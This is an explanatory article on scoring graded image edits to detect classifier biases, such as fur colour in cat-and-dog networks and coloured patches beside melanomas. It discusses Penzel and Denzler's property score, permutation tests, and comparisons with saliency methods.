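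The forward version predates Penzel and Denzler's paper. Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, call it total variation and use it to search for unsuspected biases. Their program generates a series of pictures along a direction in a generative model's latent space, runs the classifier on them, and adjusts the direction to maximize the average change in the output.

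Without a restriction, this search could return a direction that changes the attribute the classifier is supposed to predict. For example, turning a man into a woman is bound to change a gender classifier's output a great deal. Li and Xu therefore penalize directions that overlap with that attribute. Penzel and Denzler's score has no such penalty, so someone has to check that the edits leave the animal itself unchanged.

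### Two pictures and the causal concept effect

A series can consist of just two pictures, one without the property and one with it. Both gradient estimates then equal the difference between the two outputs, and the score becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|f_0 - f_1| + |f_1 - f_0|\big) = |f_0 - f_1|.$$

The score is related to CaCE, the average difference in output between pictures with and without a concept. Goyal and colleagues average the signed differences, while Penzel and Denzler take the absolute value first. For a single photograph, Penzel and Denzler don't average over pictures.

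The order of these two operations matters when there are several photographs. Effects of +0.3 and −0.3 in two photographs cancel out in CaCE, while the average two-picture score is 0.3. If the output moves in the same direction in every photograph, CaCE and the average two-picture score are equal except possibly in sign. Penzel and Denzler demonstrate the connection in this case. The average two-picture score is never smaller than the absolute value of CaCE.

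Keeping opposite effects from cancelling also keeps errors from cancelling. Suppose a network ignores fur colour, but small flaws in the edited pictures push its output up or down by 0.02 at random. Over many photographs, CaCE would approach zero, while the average score would stay at 0.02. Even a property with no effect therefore normally gets a small positive score.

### Rises and falls

A longer series can also detect an effect that grows and then disappears, as Penzel and Denzler expect of hair colour in an age classifier. Suppose the classifier's outputs for "old" are 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 as the hair changes from brown through grey to white. The first and last outputs are the same, so comparing only brown with white hair shows no effect, while the graded score is 0.20.

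If the same numbers were results for six doses of a drug, the curve would also show that the third and fourth doses work best. Penzel and Denzler consider this another advantage of graded interventions.

The score registers such a rise and fall only because it uses absolute values. Adding more pictures would not be enough on its own. An earlier score from the same research group averages the signed gradient. In *Facing Asymmetry*, Büchner, Penzel and colleagues (2024) used it to study 17 classifiers of facial expressions, which often fail on patients with paralysis on one side of the face. They rendered synthetic faces and varied their symmetry in ten steps by limiting how far one half of the face could move. For each classifier and expression, they averaged the change in output per step of added symmetry.

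Every average in their results is positive, so more symmetrical faces got higher outputs for the intended expression. The largest average was 0.0373, or about 3.7 percentage points per step, for one classifier's surprise output.

But a signed average uses very little of a curve. With forward differences, each output in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so

$$(f_2 - f_1) + (f_3 - f_2) + \dots + (f_N - f_{N-1}) = f_N - f_1.$$

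The signed average depends only on the outputs at the two ends of the series or, with NumPy's central differences, on those two and the outputs next to them. For the hair-colour series, it is zero however many pictures there are between brown and white. The signed average was a reasonable choice for Büchner and colleagues because they expected outputs to fall as faces became less symmetrical.

### What the score leaves out

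The hair-colour series scores 0.20. A steady climb from 0 to 1 over six pictures gets the same score, though the two curves have very different shapes. The table gives five more invented series, and in each the output moves a total distance of 0.40. The prediction flips wherever the output crosses 0.5.

| Outputs for "cat" | Flips | Score, forward | Score, central |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.13, 0.21, 0.29, 0.37, 0.45 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
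| 0.30, 0.38, 0.46, 0.54, 0.62, 0.70 | 1 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.70, 0.62, 0.54, 0.46, 0.38, 0.30 | 1 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 1 | 0.080 | 0.067 |
| 0.30, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 1 | 0.080 | 0.100 |

In a sixth series, the output alternates between 0.42 and just over 0.50, crossing the threshold at every step. The forward score is again 0.080, but the central score is only 0.027, because each picture's two neighbours have the same output.

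The first three rows show that the score does not reflect the direction of the change or whether the prediction flipped. The last two show that the central estimate counts a sudden jump at either end of the series one and a half times as much as the same jump in the middle, because the end pictures get the full difference and the others get only half.

If a curve only rises or only falls, its forward score is the distance between the first and last outputs divided by the number of steps. A gentle slope and a sharp threshold with the same endpoints get the same score, so only the curve itself shows whether a network's output shifts gradually or switches at a particular shade.

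This also affects averages over several photographs. Penzel and Denzler found that the score of an average curve can differ from the scores of the individual curves, and they attribute this to the edits taking hold at different text scales. Different onsets can't fully explain the difference. If one output goes 0, 1, 1, 1 and another goes 0, 0, 0, 1, both have a forward score of one third, and so does their average, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1. The score drops only if some curves reverse direction. The series 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 0 score two thirds each, but their average scores one third because the fall in one partly cancels the rise in the other. Scoring each photograph first and then averaging the scores is safer.

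### The number of pictures

The score is a change per step, so it shrinks as the steps get smaller. If the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 over six pictures, the score is 1/5, or 0.20. The same rise over the 92 pictures of the published fur-colour series gives 1/91, or about 0.011. Scores from series of different lengths are therefore not comparable, even for the same network and photograph.

The choice of where to stop matters for the same reason. Adding six more pictures to the worked example, all with an output of 0.95, would lower its forward score from 0.17 to 0.077, even though the network would be the same.

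On the example dog, the two biased networks scored about 0.011 for fur colour, which matches a single swing from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The unbiased network scored 0.0099, which is surprisingly high because it never changed its prediction, so its output for "cat" must have stayed below 0.5. An output that rose steadily from 0 to 0.5 would score only about 0.0055. Even with a sudden jump at one end, an output that stayed below 0.5 and never fell could not score more than 0.0082. If Penzel and Denzler computed the score from all 92 pictures and from outputs between 0 and 1, the unbiased network's output must have gone down as well as up along the way.

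Multiplying the forward score by the number of steps gives the total distance travelled, which removes most of the dependence on length. In the worked example the total is 0.85, and it stays at 0.85 if further pictures leave the output unchanged. If the outputs are noisy, the total still grows with length because each extra picture adds a small jump.

If measurements of the property itself are available, it is even better to divide by the property's total change. Suppose the brightness of the dog's fur falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.2 while the output moves a total of 0.85. The response is then 0.85/0.6, or about 1.4 units of output per unit of brightness. This scale allows comparisons between series with different numbers of pictures, as long as they cover the same range of brightness.

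### The permutation test

A high score can also come from noise. If a network's 92 outputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, the average difference between neighbours would be about 0.33, thirty times the score of a steady rise from 0 to 1. Penzel and Denzler therefore add a test of whether the order of the outputs matters:

1. Compute the score for the outputs in their original order.
2. Shuffle the outputs at random, so that each one lands at an arbitrary edit strength, and compute the score again.
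3. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times.
4. Find the share of shuffles with a score at least as extreme as the original. This share is the p-value.
5. Call the response significant if the p-value is below 0.01.

The test takes little time, because it reuses the recorded outputs and doesn't run the classifier again.

A smooth response passes the test by having an extremely low score compared with its shuffled versions, even though a large score suggests a strong response. In the worked example, the original forward score is 0.17. After a shuffle, neighbouring outputs can come from anywhere in the series, and the average difference between two randomly chosen outputs is 0.44, so the original score is unusually low.

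The published pseudo-code leaves the direction of the comparison open, with a note that it depends on the statistic. Büchner and colleagues count the shuffles whose score is larger in absolute value than the original score. This makes sense for a signed average, because shuffling tends to bring it close to zero. Applying the same rule to the unsigned score would give a p-value near 1 for a perfectly steady rise.

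### Comparison with Pearson correlation

Pearson's correlation coefficient, the familiar test for a relation between two quantities, measures how closely the points follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Penzel and Denzler ran their shuffle test with both this coefficient and their own score on artificial curves: random noise, a sine wave, a parabola, a step and a zigzag. They report that their score detects periodic changes and changes without a linear trend, and that it rejects even strong noise.

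The calculations in the next table show why this works, though they are not from the paper. Each curve has 92 outputs between 0 and 1, and the scores use forward differences.

| Curve | Score | Average score after shuffling | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.011 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| One full sine wave | 0.022 | 0.41 | −0.77 |
| Parabola, lowest in the middle | 0.022 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
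| Step in the middle | 0.011 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Zigzag between 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Random noise | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | about 0 |

Pearson correlation misses the parabola completely, because the fall in the first half cancels the rise in the second. It detects a single sine wave, but the correlation weakens as the number of waves grows and would be only about −0.16 with five full waves. The property score separates all these curves from their shuffled versions, and noise is the only row in which shuffling makes no difference.

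The step has no gradient at the jump because the output changes infinitely fast there. Finite differences avoid this problem because they only compare outputs at separate points. This is useful for classifiers, which may well switch abruptly once a property passes some threshold.

The zigzag's original score is higher than its shuffled scores, so the test has to count unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones. Penzel and Denzler also switched from central to forward differences for this curve. With central differences, the zigzag would score about 0.022, the same as a gentle wave, even though its output swings from one extreme to the other at every step.

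### What a significant result means

The test's null hypothesis is that every order of the outputs is equally likely. Rejecting it means that the output depends in some way on position in the series. The hypothesis doesn't involve the size of the effect, and for a short series its implications can be worked out exactly by counting the possible orders.

With forward differences, the total distance the output travels is at least the gap between its lowest and highest values, and it equals that gap only if the values are in rising or falling order. Six different values can be arranged in 720 orders, and only two of these reach the minimum. Six rising outputs therefore always have a p-value of 2/720, or 0.003, and count as significant. Five rising outputs have 120 possible orders, so their p-value is 2/120, or 0.017, which is too high to pass at the 0.01 level.

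The p-value does not depend on the size of the rise. The outputs 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 have the same p-value as 0.5010, 0.5020, 0.5040, 0.5070, 0.5090, 0.5095, even though the second series rises by less than one percentage point in total. Multiplying all outputs by a constant multiplies the original score and every shuffled score equally, so their comparison stays the same.

Central differences are less sensitive in short series. In the worked example, swapping the first two outputs, the middle two or the last two does not change the central score. Combining these swaps and including the reversed orders gives 16 orders with the same minimum score, so the p-value is 16/720, or 0.022. The same six outputs are therefore significant with one estimate but not with the other. For six evenly spaced outputs, 36 orders reach the minimum and the p-value is 0.05. With 92 pictures, there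 are so many possible orders that these ties no longer matter for a steady rise.

These counts include ties with the original score, as is usual. Counting only strictly lower scores would give any rising series a p-value of zero, even one with three pictures. Researchers also commonly count the original order as one of the shuffles, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/10,001 after 10,000 shuffles. Penzel and Denzler's pseudo-code doesn't do this, so it can return exactly zero.

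For a graded edit series, the null hypothesis is almost certain to be false before anyone runs the test. Neighbouring pictures look nearly the same, so a network usually gives them similar outputs. The outputs therefore change smoothly along the series, and any smooth curve of reasonable length tends to pass the test. If the pictures get slightly blurrier as the text scale rises, a network that responds to blur but not to fur colour will also pass.

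Published results fit this expectation. All of Penzel and Denzler's background edits were significant despite tiny scores, and a network that did no better than guessing passed 19 of 101 tests, where chance would produce about one. Büchner and colleagues, who used the signed score, note that a small effect can be significant. One of their classifiers changed its output for fear by an average of 0.0002 per step, and the result was significant for all 200 synthetic faces. Another changed its output for surprise by 0.0206 per step, about a hundred times as much, but the result was significant for only 129.

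A strong response can also fail the test. Suppose a network's output stays at 0 for 91 pictures and jumps to 1 on the last. A shuffle gives the same low forward score whenever the single 1 lands at either end, which happens in 2 of 92 cases. The p-value is therefore 0.022, so the response is not significant even though the prediction has flipped. One more picture with an output of 1 would lower the p-value to about 0.0005. Extending the series a little is therefore worthwhile when a prediction flips near the end, provided the pictures still look right.

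The test is most useful when neighbouring pictures can differ for reasons unrelated to the property. This happens when the editor starts from new random noise for each picture, or when someone rephotographs a real object at each step. A curve that fails the test in those conditions may be only scatter. For a smooth series from one noise sample, passing the test adds very little to what the curve already shows.

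### Comparing with other edits

A more demanding comparison would use different edits instead of shuffling the outputs. The experimenter makes several series from the same photograph, with the same number of pictures but with edits that should not matter, and checks whether the score for fur colour is higher than the scores for these series. This tests whether the network responds more to darker fur than to edits in general, which is closer to what a user wants to know.

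The p-value depends on the number of control edits. If the fur-colour score is higher than the scores of all 19 controls, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. A p-value of 0.01 requires 99 controls. At the editing speeds measured for MGIE, 99 series of 92 pictures would take about 12 hours in batches of eight. The p-value is also valid only if the controls are as likely to disturb the picture as the edit of interest, and it is hard to find that many comparable edits. A handful of controls is therefore more realistic for a single photograph, and even three or four show what size of score is normal for that picture.

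Testing many properties or photographs makes false positives more likely. At the 0.01 level, 200 tests of true null hypotheses would produce about two significant results by chance. Büchner and colleagues correct for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which compares the smallest p-value with the significance level divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with the level divided by that number minus one, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. For 200 tests at the 0.01 level, the first threshold is 0.00005. Ten thousand shuffles can't produce a p-value that small if the original order counts as one of them, so the experimenter would need at least 20,000.

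### What to report

These summaries belong together because each leaves out something that another contains. The response curve shows the direction and shape of the change. The score allows comparisons between networks if they were given the same pictures. The flip point shows whether the answer changed and at what edit strength, and the p-value helps rule out random scatter.

The score should be reported with the number of pictures, the range of edit strengths and the type of finite difference, since each can change it. To interpret the p-value, a reader also needs to know which direction counted as extreme and how ties were handled. The report should also include the outputs for the first and last pictures, because together with the score they show whether the output reversed direction. If the total distance travelled is clearly larger than the distance between these two outputs, the output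 reversed direction at some point.

For the worked example, such a report could be short: "Over six pictures of increasingly dark fur, the output for 'cat' rose from 0.10 to 0.95 without reversing. The average change per step was 0.17 (forward differences). The prediction changed from dog to cat between the third and fourth pictures. Of the 720 possible orders of the outputs, two had a score this low (p = 0.003)." A reader could then check whether anything besides the fur had changed between the third and fourth pictures.

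## Tests on models with a known bias

A score for fur colour is useful only if it is higher for networks that rely on fur colour. To check this, Penzel and Denzler ran two experiments on networks with a known bias, which they created by choosing training pictures in which fur colour, or a coloured patch on the skin, was associated with one of the classes. They also compared their score with saliency methods, which mark the image regions that mattered for a prediction.

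### Three cat-and-dog networks

The experiment starts with 8,005 training pictures: 1,740 dark cats, 2,260 light cats, 1,864 dark dogs and 2,141 light dogs. The unbiased network learned from all of them. The dark-cats network learned only from the dark cats and light dogs, and the dark-dogs network only from the light cats and dark dogs. In the full set, 43.5% of the cats and 46.5% of the dogs are dark, so fur colour barely helps to tell the species apart.

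All three are ConvMixers, a simple kind of convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture. Penzel and Denzler trained each for 100 passes through its pictures and then measured its accuracy on three sets of new ones:

| Network | All test pictures | Dark cats, light dogs | Light cats, dark dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 90.7% | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| Dark-cats | 69.4% | 93.9% | 45.8% |
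| Dark-dogs | 70.9% | 48.5% | 92.8% |

These accuracies are evidence of the bias without relying on any edited pictures. A network that used only fur colour would misclassify nearly every animal with the reversed colours, and one that ignored fur colour would do about as well as before. The biased networks still get nearly half of the reversed animals right, so fur colour seems to outweigh everything else in roughly half of the pictures. The accuracies don't show which pictures those are.

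### One light-furred dog

For the example dog, the fur-colour scores were 0.0099 for the unbiased network, 0.0109 for the dark-cats network and 0.0110 for the dark-dogs network. Both biased networks' predictions changed with the fur colour, while the unbiased network predicted "dog" throughout.

The background scores were much lower, at 0.00060, 0.00006 and 0.00013 in the same order, and no prediction flipped. Over 92 pictures, even the highest score is a total movement of only about five percentage points. All the responses were statistically significant, but a smooth curve passes the permutation test almost regardless of how little it moves.

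The unbiased network's fur score was only about 10% lower than those of the biased networks. Part of its response may come from a real but mild reliance on fur colour. In the first version of their paper, Penzel and Denzler connect the rise in the network's output for "cat" with its slightly better accuracy on dark cats and light dogs. The gap is 3.3 percentage points, with about 1,000 pictures in each group, and is unlikely to be chance. There is no obvious reason for it in the training data, since dark fur was slightly more common among the dogs.

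The score is high enough to suggest that the output for "cat" fell at some points during the edit as well as rising. If darker fur only raised the network's output for "cat", the output should not fall. Some of the movement may therefore come from other changes MGIE made to the picture as the edit grew stronger.

On this dog, then, the prediction flips separated the biased networks from the unbiased one much more clearly than the scores did.

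### All the test pictures

Penzel and Denzler repeated the fur edit on all the test pictures, making light animals dark and dark animals light. They also reported scores for ten light dogs and ten dark cats whose edits they had checked by hand.

| Pictures | Unbiased | Dark-cats network | Dark-dogs network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example dog, made dark | 0.0099 | 0.0109 | 0.0110 |
| Ten checked light dogs, made dark | 0.0060 | 0.0086 | 0.0089 |
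| Ten checked dark cats, made light | 0.0064 | 0.0121 | 0.0108 |
| All light dogs, made dark | 0.0009 | 0.0034 | 0.0030 |
| All dark cats, made light | 0.0015 | 0.0047 | 0.0031 |
| All light cats, made dark | 0.0010 | 0.0025 | 0.0041 |
| All dark dogs, made light | 0.0011 | 0.0030 | 0.0039 |

Averaged over all pictures, the biased networks' scores are two to four times as high as the unbiased network's in all four groups, and the unbiased network is the only one whose average prediction never flips. The example dog was far from typical, as the unbiased network's score for it is eleven times the average for light dogs, though the image scale and the wording of the instruction also differed slightly.

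The accuracies give a rough check on the size of these scores. The dark-cats network's accuracy falls by 48 percentage points when the fur colours are reversed in real pictures. If edited pictures had the same effect as real ones, its output should move by about 0.48 on average. If these series also contained 92 pictures, its four average scores correspond to total movements between 0.23 and 0.43. For the dark-dogs network, the expected movement is about 0.44, and the scores correspond to movements between 0.27 and 0.37.

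The agreement is reasonably good. The edits produce less movement, possibly because MGIE doesn't fully darken or lighten every animal, and animals whose fur hardly changes lower the average. The opposite happens with the unbiased network, whose accuracy differs by only three points between the two colour patterns but whose output moves by 0.08 to 0.14. A movement of around 0.1 may therefore be normal for this edit even when a network makes little use of fur colour.

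In every group, the higher of the two biased scores belongs to the network whose training data included that kind of animal. Flaws in the edited pictures could explain this if strong edits make any network less certain. The lost certainty would add to the movement when the edit leads the network away from a confident, correct answer, but subtract from it when the edit gives the animal a familiar colour and should make the network more confident.

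The hand-checked pictures are less reassuring than the overall averages. For the ten light dogs, the biased networks scored only about one and a half times as high as the unbiased one. The unbiased network's score on these ten was almost seven times its average for all light dogs, while the biased networks' scores were about three times their averages. The unbiased network apparently also responds when the fur actually turns black. This agrees with the independence tests, whose majority vote also linked its output to fur colour.

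A high score on one picture is therefore weak evidence that a network learned from biased data. Comparing several networks on the same pictures is more informative, but someone examining a single classifier doesn't have an unbiased version to compare it with.

### Coloured patches beside melanomas

The bias in the skin-lesion experiment occurs in real data. The networks distinguish melanomas from nevi, and coloured patches in the ISIC archive are associated with nevi. Penzel and Denzler trained the biased networks with patches in half of the nevus pictures and left such pictures out for the unbiased networks. They used three convolutional architectures (ResNet18, EfficientNet-B0 and ConvNeXt-S) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), which cuts the picture into squares and learns which squares to relate to each other.

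All the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Penzel and Denzler also tested the networks with these original weights, before any training on skin lesions. Those outputs have no diagnostic meaning, but they show how strongly a general-purpose network responds to a patch.

No image editor was necessary for this test. Penzel and Denzler chose ten melanoma pictures that both the biased and the unbiased networks classified correctly, and for each one they cut out five patches from other photographs. They then blended each patch $P$ into the melanoma picture $I$ with increasing opacity $\alpha$. Within the area of the patch, each pixel $p$ becomes

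$$I_\alpha(p) = (1 - \alpha)\,I(p) + \alpha\,P(p).$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the patch is invisible, and at $\alpha = 1$ it covers the skin completely. The lesion stays the same, so the correct answer is always "melanoma".

The table gives the average scores. The last column shows how much accuracy the biased network loses on test data in which the nevi have no patches.

| Architecture | Unbiased training | Biased training | ImageNet only | Accuracy lost by biased network |
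|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.00061 | 0.00531 | 0.00062 | 6.3 points |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00018 | 0.00495 | 0.00066 | 6.3 points |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00001 | 0.00519 | 0.00081 | 8.3 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00016 | 0.00208 | 0.00129 | 4.0 points |

These results are much clearer than those for fur colour. Every biased network scores at least eight times as high as the unbiased network with the same architecture. The large visual change made by an opaque patch can't by itself explain the high scores, because the unbiased networks barely respond to it.

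The networks with only ImageNet weights responded more than the unbiased lesion networks did. Penzel and Denzler suggest that large areas of colour are useful for recognising everyday objects. The unbiased networks instead learned to focus on the lesion, which is usually in the centre.

The vision transformer scored less than half as high as the other biased networks, and it was the only one of them whose average prediction stayed "melanoma" as the patch became opaque. It also lost the least accuracy without patches, so two different measurements suggest that its bias is weaker. Penzel and Denzler take this as a sign that convolutional networks learn the patches more strongly. But the comparison includes only one transformer, so the cause could be something else about this network.

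Ordinary accuracy tests would have been misleading for these classifiers. On test data where half of the nevi had patches, the biased version of every architecture was more accurate than the unbiased version, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the biased one. Test data without patches reveal a loss of four to eight points, but don't show what happens when a patch lies beside a melanoma. The blended pictures do show this, and in them the three biased convolutional networks on average classified the melanoma as harmless.

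### How saliency methods work

A saliency method returns a map with a number for each pixel or region, showing how much it contributed to the output. Penzel and Denzler used these methods on the cat-and-dog networks:

- **Occlusion** covers one small square at a time with grey and records how much the output changes. Here the squares were 9 by 9 pixels and moved four pixels at a time.
- **LIME** divides the picture into about 100 patches of similar colour and hides random combinations of them. It then fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, and the weight of each patch in that model is its value on the map.
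- **Grad-CAM** uses the last convolutional layer, where each filter has a coarse map of the places it responds to. It weights these maps by how strongly the output depends on each filter, and adds them up.
- **Integrated gradients** follows a straight path from a baseline picture, often a plain black one, to the photograph. It adds up the output's sensitivity to each pixel along the way.

For a photograph $x$, a baseline $b$ and a network output $f$, integrated gradients gives pixel $j$ the value

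$$\phi_j(x) = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b + t\,(x - b)\big)\,dt.$$

With a black baseline, $x_j - b_j$ is zero for a black pixel, so the pixel's value on the map is zero too. Black fur could then determine the prediction without showing up on the map. A grey baseline has the same problem with grey fur.

On the example dog, many of the maps marked the head as the most important region. LIME coloured the head according to each network's bias, and the colours reversed when Penzel and Denzler darkened the fur. But a map of the original photograph alone did not show which property of the head mattered, and it was hard to tell the biased networks from the unbiased one by their LIME maps.

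### A contest in predicting changes

Penzel and Denzler compared their property score with saliency methods quantitatively by testing how well each could tell whether an edit changes the network's output. "Output" here presumably means the predicted class, since the raw output nearly always changes a little. They predicted a change whenever the property score exceeded a threshold. For each saliency method, they made one map before the edit and one after it, then applied a threshold to the mean squared difference between the two maps. They chose each threshold to give the highest accuracy.

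The test used 150 pictures per class for fur colour and 100 melanoma pictures for the patches. The skin-lesion figures are averages over the biased and unbiased versions of each architecture.

| Network | Property score | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased cats and dogs | 86.1% | 84.7% | 84.8% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Dark-cats | 84.3% | 61.4% | 64.8% | 67.7% | 58.6% |
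| Dark-dogs | 82.2% | 64.2% | 64.1% | 67.1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.5% | 80.0% | 78.6% | 78.8% | 76.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 94.3% | 79.0% | 73.8% | 75.4% | 73.9% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 92.9% | 78.0% | 75.5% | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.1% | 80.3% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 76.0% |

Two other saliency methods, Kernel SHAP and DeepLIFT, performed similarly. The property score therefore leads by about 15 to 26 percentage points on the biased cat-and-dog networks and by about 15 to 22 points on skin lesions.

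We probably can't learn much about any of the methods from the figures for the unbiased cat-and-dog network. If 85% of the edits leave the class unchanged, always answering "no change" is right 85% of the time, and a threshold chosen for the best accuracy will do at least that well. All the saliency methods scored within 0.2 points of each other, as we would expect if none of them improved on this answer.

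The same problem may affect the skin-lesion figures. If patches hardly ever change an unbiased network's prediction, any method can score nearly 100% on that network by always answering "no change". If it then guessed on the biased network, it would average about 75% across the two, close to what most of the saliency methods achieved.

### Whether the contest was fair

The contest is about how the outputs change, and the property score has an advantage because it is computed from those same outputs. Anyone who has them can be right every time by comparing the first prediction with the last.

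The score gets only 82 to 86% on cats and dogs because it discards part of this information. A large movement can leave the class unchanged and a small one can flip it, so no threshold on the amount of movement classifies every case correctly. The comparison therefore measures how closely large movements are associated with flips, not how well the score predicts something the experimenter hasn't already observed.

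Saliency methods, on the other hand, lose information when their maps are reduced to an average squared difference. This is easiest to demonstrate for integrated gradients, which has a property called completeness. The values on the map add up to the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the baseline, $f(x) - f(b)$. If $x'$ is the edited picture, subtracting one sum from the other gives

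$$\sum_j \phi_j(x') - \sum_j \phi_j(x) = [f(x') - f(b)] - [f(x) - f(b)] = f(x') - f(x).$$

The sums of the two integrated gradients maps differ by exactly the change in the output. Suppose the output for "cat" is 0.3 for the baseline, 0.1 for the light dog and 0.9 for the dark one. The first map adds up to −0.2 and the second to 0.6, a difference of 0.8. These sums would have provided at least as much information about the change as the property score uses. But the maps would then have been unnecessary, because subtracting one dog's output from the other's gives the same number.

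The squared difference can also be large when the output stays the same. Integrated gradients multiplies the network's sensitivity to each pixel by that pixel's distance from the baseline, so darkening the fur changes the map even if the sensitivity stays the same. If some of these changes raise the output and others lower it equally, their effects on the output cancel, but each change still adds to the squared difference.

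Choosing the thresholds that give the best accuracy makes every figure somewhat optimistic, but this is a smaller problem because all the methods were treated the same way and each has only one threshold to adjust. Penzel and Denzler report that their lead on skin lesions is statistically significant (p < 0.002), which makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't show that the task was well designed.

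A harder test would give each method only the original photograph and require it to predict the effect of a future edit. The property score could not be tested this way, because it requires the edited pictures. A comparison with the plain difference between the first and last outputs would show whether the pictures in between add anything.

### Other evidence on saliency methods

A single map of the original photograph is a poor guide to what an edit would do, and a proof gives stronger evidence of this than the contest does. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that when features act separately, each gets the value it would have by itself.

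If two networks with a single input feature both output 0.9 for the photograph and 0.1 for the baseline, completeness requires an attribution of 0.8 for that feature in both. But one network's output may be flat around the photograph's feature value, while the other's rises steeply there. A small change to the feature would then have no effect on the first output and a large effect on the second, even though the attributions are the same.

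Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features. Let sensitivity be the probability of detecting that a network responds to a feature, and specificity the probability of correctly finding that it doesn't, each for the least favourable network. Any rule based only on the map then satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

and tossing a coin does equally well. The theorem requires the possible networks to include sufficiently varied functions, which ordinary neural networks do.

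A worst case may not be typical, so they also ran experiments with trained networks. On image data, integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing, as did LIME and two gradient methods that the theorem doesn't cover. However, these tests changed one pixel at a time, which is very different from changing the colour of a dog's coat.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly on inputs changed to test it. A graded edit series does this for a property that can be named. Their result supports the general approach of editing and rerunning, but not any particular way of scoring the outputs.

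Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested saliency maps on networks with biases planted by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. To confirm that a network had learned the bias, they added the same feature to new pictures and checked that more than 85% of the predictions switched to that class. They used this intervention as the reference for judging the maps.

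When the researchers knew what to look for, the maps marked visible features such as the tag. For X-rays of hands, the maps' similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. But the similarity was still between 0.46 and 0.61 for normal networks that ignored the tag, so somebody who saw a bright tag on such a map could easily conclude that a sound network was biased. None of the maps reliably revealed the blurred background.

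Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a network. For a biased network, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, a saliency method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture. Telling participants about the possible bias did not lower the median with SmoothGrad. Only TCAV, which tests a named concept, led informed participants to reject the biased network, with a median of 2.

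*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common way to evaluate different types of explanation when the bias is unknown and argues, more optimistically, that some of them may be effective. Graded edits have no advantage in that situation, because somebody has to think of the property before editing it.

### Using saliency maps and edits together

Penzel and Denzler describe their method as a complement to saliency methods, not a replacement. A saliency map can help a researcher choose a property to test. If it marks an area beside the lesion, the researcher can notice the patch there and blend patches into other pictures. The map is easy to make and covers the whole picture, while the edit tests one specific explanation for the marked area.

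Maps may also help researchers check an edit. Suppose an edit darkens a dog's fur and the prediction changes to "cat", but the new map mainly marks the background. The researcher would then have reason to look for an unintended change there before attributing the new prediction to fur colour. If the map marks the dog's head instead, the ears could still be responsible, so the researcher would also need an edit that changes the ears and leaves the fur light.

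## Findings on models whose reliance was unknown

In the cat-and-dog and skin-lesion experiments, Penzel and Denzler knew from the training data which networks should respond. People examining an ordinary classifier usually don't know this. Penzel and Denzler also applied graded interventions to networks in which nobody had planted a bias, namely age classifiers and CLIP, and Büchner and colleagues did the same with facial expression classifiers.

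### Grey hair in age classifiers

Penzel and Denzler trained networks to distinguish CelebA portraits labeled "young" from the rest, using equal numbers of both. They trained each of eight architectures twice, once from ImageNet weights and once from random weights, for 100 epochs, or passes through the training pictures. They tested 101 versions of each network, one from before training and one from after each epoch, on the same series of pictures, in which one young person's black hair turns grey-white.

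The table gives the final accuracy, the average score for hair colour over the 101 versions, and the number of versions whose prediction flipped during the edit.

| Architecture | Accuracy, pre-trained | Accuracy, random start | Score, pre-trained | Score, random start | Flips, pre-trained | Flips, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvMixer | 86.1% | 81.5% | 0.0145 | 0.0114 | 32 | 49 |
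| ResNet18 | 85.4% | 84.4% | 0.0201 | 0.0038 | 55 | 10 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6% | 84.1% | 0.0115 | 0.0034 | 26 | 3 |
| MobileNetV3-L | 85.9% | 83.1% | 0.0138 | 0.0021 | 26 | 1 |
| DenseNet121 | 85.8% | 84.2% | 0.0319 | 0.0033 | 86 | 5 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 86.0% | 83.6% | 0.0180 | 0.0024 | 42 | 1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.5% | 72.5% | 0.0178 | 0.0085 | 54 | 55 |
| SwinT-S | 85.7% | 50.3% | 0.0227 | 0.00001 | 67 | 0 |

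Every pre-trained network has a higher average score than its randomly initialised counterpart. The gap is widest for DenseNet121, which scores 0.032 with 86 flips when pre-trained and 0.003 with 5 flips when randomly initialised. The score doesn't show the direction of the effect, but Penzel and Denzler also report correlations between edit strength and output. For the pre-trained networks, these average between −0.33 and −0.81, so the output for "young" tended to fall as the hair turned grey. This direction is expected because grey hair is less common among the young in CelebA.

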